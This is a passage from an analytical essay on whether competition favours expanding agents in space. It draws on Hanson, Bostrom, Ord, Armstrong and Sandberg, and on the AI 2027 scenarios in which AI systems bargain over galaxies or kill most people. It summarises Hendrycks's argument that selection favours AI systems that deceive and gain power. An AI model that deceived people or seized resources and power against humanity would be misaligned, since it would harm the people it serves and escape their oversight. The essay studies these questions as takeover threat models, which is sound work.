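| What people want | Worth of Veld's deal, from 0 (extinction) to 1 (all of space) | What their negotiator should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| As many happy lives as possible | 0.25 | A larger share, and good use of it |
| Health, safety, family and a home | Nearly 1 | Security on Earth and nearby |
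| A higher rank than other people | Nearly 1, if ranks stay the same | Rules for dividing the human share |
| A higher rank than the AI systems | Low | More than Deep-2 gets |
| No suffering anywhere | Depends on the AI systems' plans | Rules that bind every settler |
| Space left wild | Low, but human settlement of all space is no better | Limits on expansion by both sides |

People with linear preferences would consider Veld's deal closer in value to the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which almost everyone dies, than to a future in which humans kept everything. People with satiable preferences would think the reverse and would quickly accept the deal, while people with linear preferences might prefer to fight.

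What people want could also affect which ending occurs. OpenBrain's committee decides whether to slow down by a margin of two votes. A member who shared Bostrom's concern for all future lives would gladly wait decades to make success slightly more likely. A member who mainly wanted people alive today to live very long lives would feel more pressure to hurry, since many of them would die of old age during a long delay. Bostrom notes that such a person has to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

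In the slowdown ending, if Safer-4 had acted for people with modest wants, it could have offered DeepCent-2 nearly all of space and asked for much more in return, such as inspections of every Chinese data centre or a share of power for ordinary Chinese citizens. Humanity might have kept only the Milky Way, but it would still have had hundreds of billions of stars and lost almost nothing that it wanted.

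Such a humanity would have two reasons to hesitate. Like an AI system that wants only a small research station, it might not feel safe beside far stronger neighbours, unless stars were much easier to defend than to attack. Its descendants might also want more than it did, as Forethought expects of people who become very rich. Releasing distant galaxies to the AI systems in stages, like the supplement's 10% portions, would let later generations change their minds about the remaining galaxies.

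## Whether competition favours agents that expand

A forecaster could expect agents that want everything to end up owning nearly everything, because those that keep expanding will eventually hold more than those that stop. This could happen even if humanity has modest wants and gives most galaxies away, and even if some AI systems never ask for them. The argument holds whatever agents typically want, as long as a few expand and nobody stops them.

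### A small minority that keeps growing

Imagine 1,000 settlements with one star system each. In 999 of them, people are content with what they have. The remaining one keeps founding settlements that share its outlook, and it doubles its holdings every thousand years.

| Years | Systems held by the contented | Systems held by the expander | Expander's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
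| 5,000 | 999 | 32 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 20,000 | 999 | 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

Anyone who predicted how space would be used from a typical founder's goals would be badly wrong within 10,000 years. The numbers are the same whatever causes the expansion, whether it is a desire for resources, a religious duty to spread, or a faulty probe that never stops copying itself.

The contented settlers still have 999 systems, which is all they wanted, though their share of the total shrinks. They can ignore the expander as long as a settled system is much easier to hold than to capture, but otherwise they too have a reason to expand.

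A slight advantage in growth would achieve much less, because the stars would run out before the advantage had time to build up. Suppose the other 999 settlements also expand, doubling their holdings every 1,100 years while the fastest doubles its holdings every 1,000. If we ignore travel time, all 10²² reachable stars would have owners after about 69,000 years, and the fastest settlement would hold only about 7% of them.

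### Competition between AI systems on Earth

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom used this kind of reasoning to conclude that if nobody controls how future minds compete, those that spend time on play, love or art could lose out to those that only work, until nothing people care about is left. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of mind do well.

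Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to the near future in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, traits that persist from one generation to the next, and variants that spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

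The conclusion depends on who selects the systems. Wheat spread across the world without any drive to expand, because farmers found it useful. As long as customers and developers choose which AI systems to copy, a system can spread by being cheap, capable and obedient. Selection would favour a desire for resources mainly if that desire made a system more useful, or if systems began to acquire computers and copy themselves without permission. Hendrycks acknowledges that people can change the outcome by shaping the motives of AI systems, limiting what the systems may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

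### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how such competition would affect settlers in space. His colonists send out "seeds", which are spacecraft that land in a new star system, build up its resources and launch more seeds. The colonists begin with varied values, or values that can change, and each colony makes its own decisions. Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so whoever lands first keeps it.

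Where there are still plenty of empty systems, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has gathered for launching seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. If a colony gathers 100 units of resources, a seed costs one unit and one seed in 50 survives, it founds two new colonies. A more impatient colony might leave as soon as it had 50 units. It would found only one, but sooner. If its descendants did the same, their numbers would hold steady while they pulled ahead of everyone else, and they would find every system in front of them empty.

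Hanson concludes that, on average, only one seed from each frontier colony survives. Colonists at the frontier value whatever keeps them in front, because lineages that valued anything else have fallen behind. He does not have to assume that most of the original colonists wanted to expand quickly.

This race rewards speed, which is different from the appetite for resources of Agent-4, whose successors cover the Earth with laboratories and data centres. Colonists in a hurry would not take a star apart if the benefits came too slowly. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. He suggests this could explain why astronomers see so much unused matter. In one survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, surrounding objects intercepted less than 1% of each star's light.

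Slower settlers with other values could follow the fastest ones and use what they left behind. Hanson calls this perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. Settlers who started from the same place and travelled at 79% of the leaders' speed would still reach about half as much space in the same time.

### Civilisations that expand by definition

Hanson returned to the subject with three co-authors to explain why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe. If a planet has to pass *n* very unlikely steps to produce advanced life, its chance of doing so within time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future.

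Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, suggest that "grabby" civilisations will have filled the universe by then, so that life like ours can only appear beforehand. They define a grabby civilisation as one that expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Their model has three inputs:

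- how often grabby civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating humanity's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin;
- how fast they expand, which must be very fast, since slower ones would probably be visible in our sky;
- the power *n*, which they estimate from the timing of events in Earth's history, with 6 as a cautious middle value.

The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

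The 1998 model explained how settlers might come to value expansion, but this one includes expansion in its definition of a grabby civilisation. Hanson and colleagues remark that humanity's descendants may never become grabby, and that this might even be desirable. Their results are compatible with almost every civilisation not expanding. Anyone who hopes that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy must assume that fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby. The model illustrates how a rare type could own half the universe, but it provides no evidence about what an AI system built on Earth would want.

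It also relies on nobody having seen any aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that machines might spread without making changes visible from far away. An empty-looking sky is good evidence that visible expansion is rare, but much weaker evidence that nothing is expanding.

If Hanson and colleagues are right, the scenarios in which space is divided up involve much less space than they appear to. Even 30 million galaxies is only 0.15% of the 20 billion that humanity could otherwise reach.

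### How much is within reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains where the figure of 20 billion comes from. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, nothing that leaves Earth today, not even light, can ever reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. More than 95% of the galaxies astronomers can see are beyond that distance. These limits assume the standard model of cosmology and might not hold if the expansion stopped accelerating.

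Starting to settle other galaxies might take surprisingly few resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that mine Mercury, use the metal to build solar collectors around the Sun, and use the extra power to mine faster. On the paper's assumptions, the machines would use up Mercury in about 31 years. The collectors would then power launchers that fire self-copying probes directly at every galaxy within range. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe delivers a 30-gram copying machine, but also consider one of 500 tonnes.

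| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within range | Time to power all launches, 30-gram machines | Time, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The machines do not exist. Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of the design are its assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies. Ten times as much large dust as they assume would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies nearest to ours. But even the slowest schedule in the table is much shorter than the life of a star. If anything like this is possible, one small faction with the use of one star could begin settling most of what is within reach.

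### The cost of waiting

Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, a loss of about three galaxies. A delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the total out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable.

An actor with no rivals therefore has almost no reason to hurry. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 loses fewer than ten galaxies by waiting from December 2027 to mid-2030. Even if it valued all galaxies equally, a one-in-a-billion increase in its chance of success would make up for about five years of delay. Lifland gave the same reason on AXRP for doubting that AI systems would rush.

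Delay can matter much more when there is a rival. If two groups send identical probes at the same speed and whoever lands first keeps the galaxy, the group that leaves a year late loses everything instead of one part in five billion.

However, over such distances a small difference in speed matters more than a head start. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light years away. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light would take 7.5 million years to get there. A rival probe that left 1,000 years later but travelled at 80.1% would arrive about 8,000 years earlier. A group that was behind could therefore do better by improving its probes than by launching immediately.

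That option disappears if the leader can prevent later launches. A group that controlled Mercury and the Sun's light could do so, which makes a head start inside the solar system far more valuable than one towards another galaxy. A weaker AI system, such as DeepCent-2 in the slowdown ending, therefore has a good reason to make a deal before anyone builds a launcher.

### Agreements made before anyone leaves

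Both of Hanson's models describe many independent groups that nobody governs. Hanson writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the goals and habits that prevail among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Plants and animals coordinate only locally, which is why biologists can use competition to predict their behaviour. A government that controlled every launch could make such predictions useless.

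An 80,000 Hours interview makes the case for settling some rules before humanity spreads too far apart to coordinate. Lifland expects more global governance anyway, because superintelligent systems might invent weapons that are easy to use and impossible to defend against, including some that could end the world.

Governing settlers after they had left would be much harder. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the distance that light can still cover, about 16.6 billion light years, as a limit on the combined length of a journey and the messages that follow it. If a probe flies 10 billion light years at nearly the speed of light, only 6.6 billion remain, so no message from the new colony can ever reach home. A colony can send a message home only if it is within half the maximum distance, and can get a reply only if it is within a third.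 Since volume grows with the cube of distance, colonies in seven-eighths of the reachable volume could never report back, and only those in one twenty-seventh could receive an answer.

An agreement would therefore have to travel with the probes, as Forethought's nightwatchmen would, and survive for billions of years. Ord warns that in that time a civilisation's values could drift so far that something very different replaced it. If a few colonies escaped the rules and expanded faster than the others, selection could begin again.

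In both scenarios that end with a bargain, the parties divide space before anyone settles it and rely on Consensus-1 to enforce the division. The bargain prevents the unrestricted competition that the selection argument requires. Selection also can't explain why the AI systems wanted so much, because their goals came from training or from their owners before they had competed for any stars.

### Expanding first and using the resources later

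Selection might favour agents that expand without favouring agents that value only expansion. An agent that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives could send out probes as fast as its rivals and create the lives after the probes had landed. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the launches would use six hours of the Sun's output, which is less than one part in seven trillion of the energy the Sun will produce in the roughly five billion years it has left. Even with the 500-tonne machines, the launches would use only about 0.0002% of that energy.

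An agent like this must be patient and must care about distant places, so it still has to satisfy the first and third of the four claims. But a forecaster couldn't infer from competition whether it wanted happy lives, paperclips or mathematical proofs. Impatient agents would lose the competition, and so would agents with a principle against taking empty galaxies.

Patient agents do less well in Hanson's model, because each stop on the way gives an advantage to colonists who put all their resources into the next launch. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson assumes short hops and therefore very many generations. If probes fly directly to their targets, two or three generations are enough to reach every star, which leaves little time for values to change.

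*Space races* notes that the direct plan uses few resources but is not designed for speed, so competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies. If keeping up with rivals took 90% of the resources in every system, patient agents would have only 10% left for what they valued. The argument for patience is therefore stronger if probes soon reach a speed beyond which more fuel hardly helps.

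### Limits to growth

Some writers doubt that expanding civilisations would last long enough to outcompete more restrained ones, which would mean that selection favours restraint. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis, whom Hanson quotes, argued in 1984 that the distances between stars force every civilisation to face the limits of growth, and that only those that replace material goals with other ones survive. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive societies destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons.

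In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggested that we see no aliens because exponential growth is unsustainable, so civilisations that attempt it either collapse or slow down. In *Against the Empire* (2008), Milan Ćirković questioned the assumption that advanced civilisations resemble empires. He thought they might prefer to stay compact and use their resources more efficiently.

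They are right that exponential growth can't continue. If settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, the volume they hold grows with the cube of time. It grows by about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years, and by 0.0003% a year after a million. The expander in the table would eventually have to stop doubling every thousand years. But settlers can keep spreading outwards even as this growth rate falls, and each colony can live on what its own resources sustain. The limits therefore don't rule out a civilisation that ends up with billions of galaxies.

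Armstrong and Sandberg object more broadly that a civilisation will stay at home only if every group able to leave wants to stay, or if someone stops those that don't. Total utilitarians, some religious groups and people escaping oppression might all want to go, and they would need only a few probes. A civilisation might also spread out to protect itself from disasters, or to reach galaxies before aliens take them.

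A government that wanted to leave space empty might still have to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it could send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe to stop anyone else from settling there. It would then control billions of galaxies without wanting to use them, and a forecaster who saw only the probes could easily mistake it for an agent that wanted everything.
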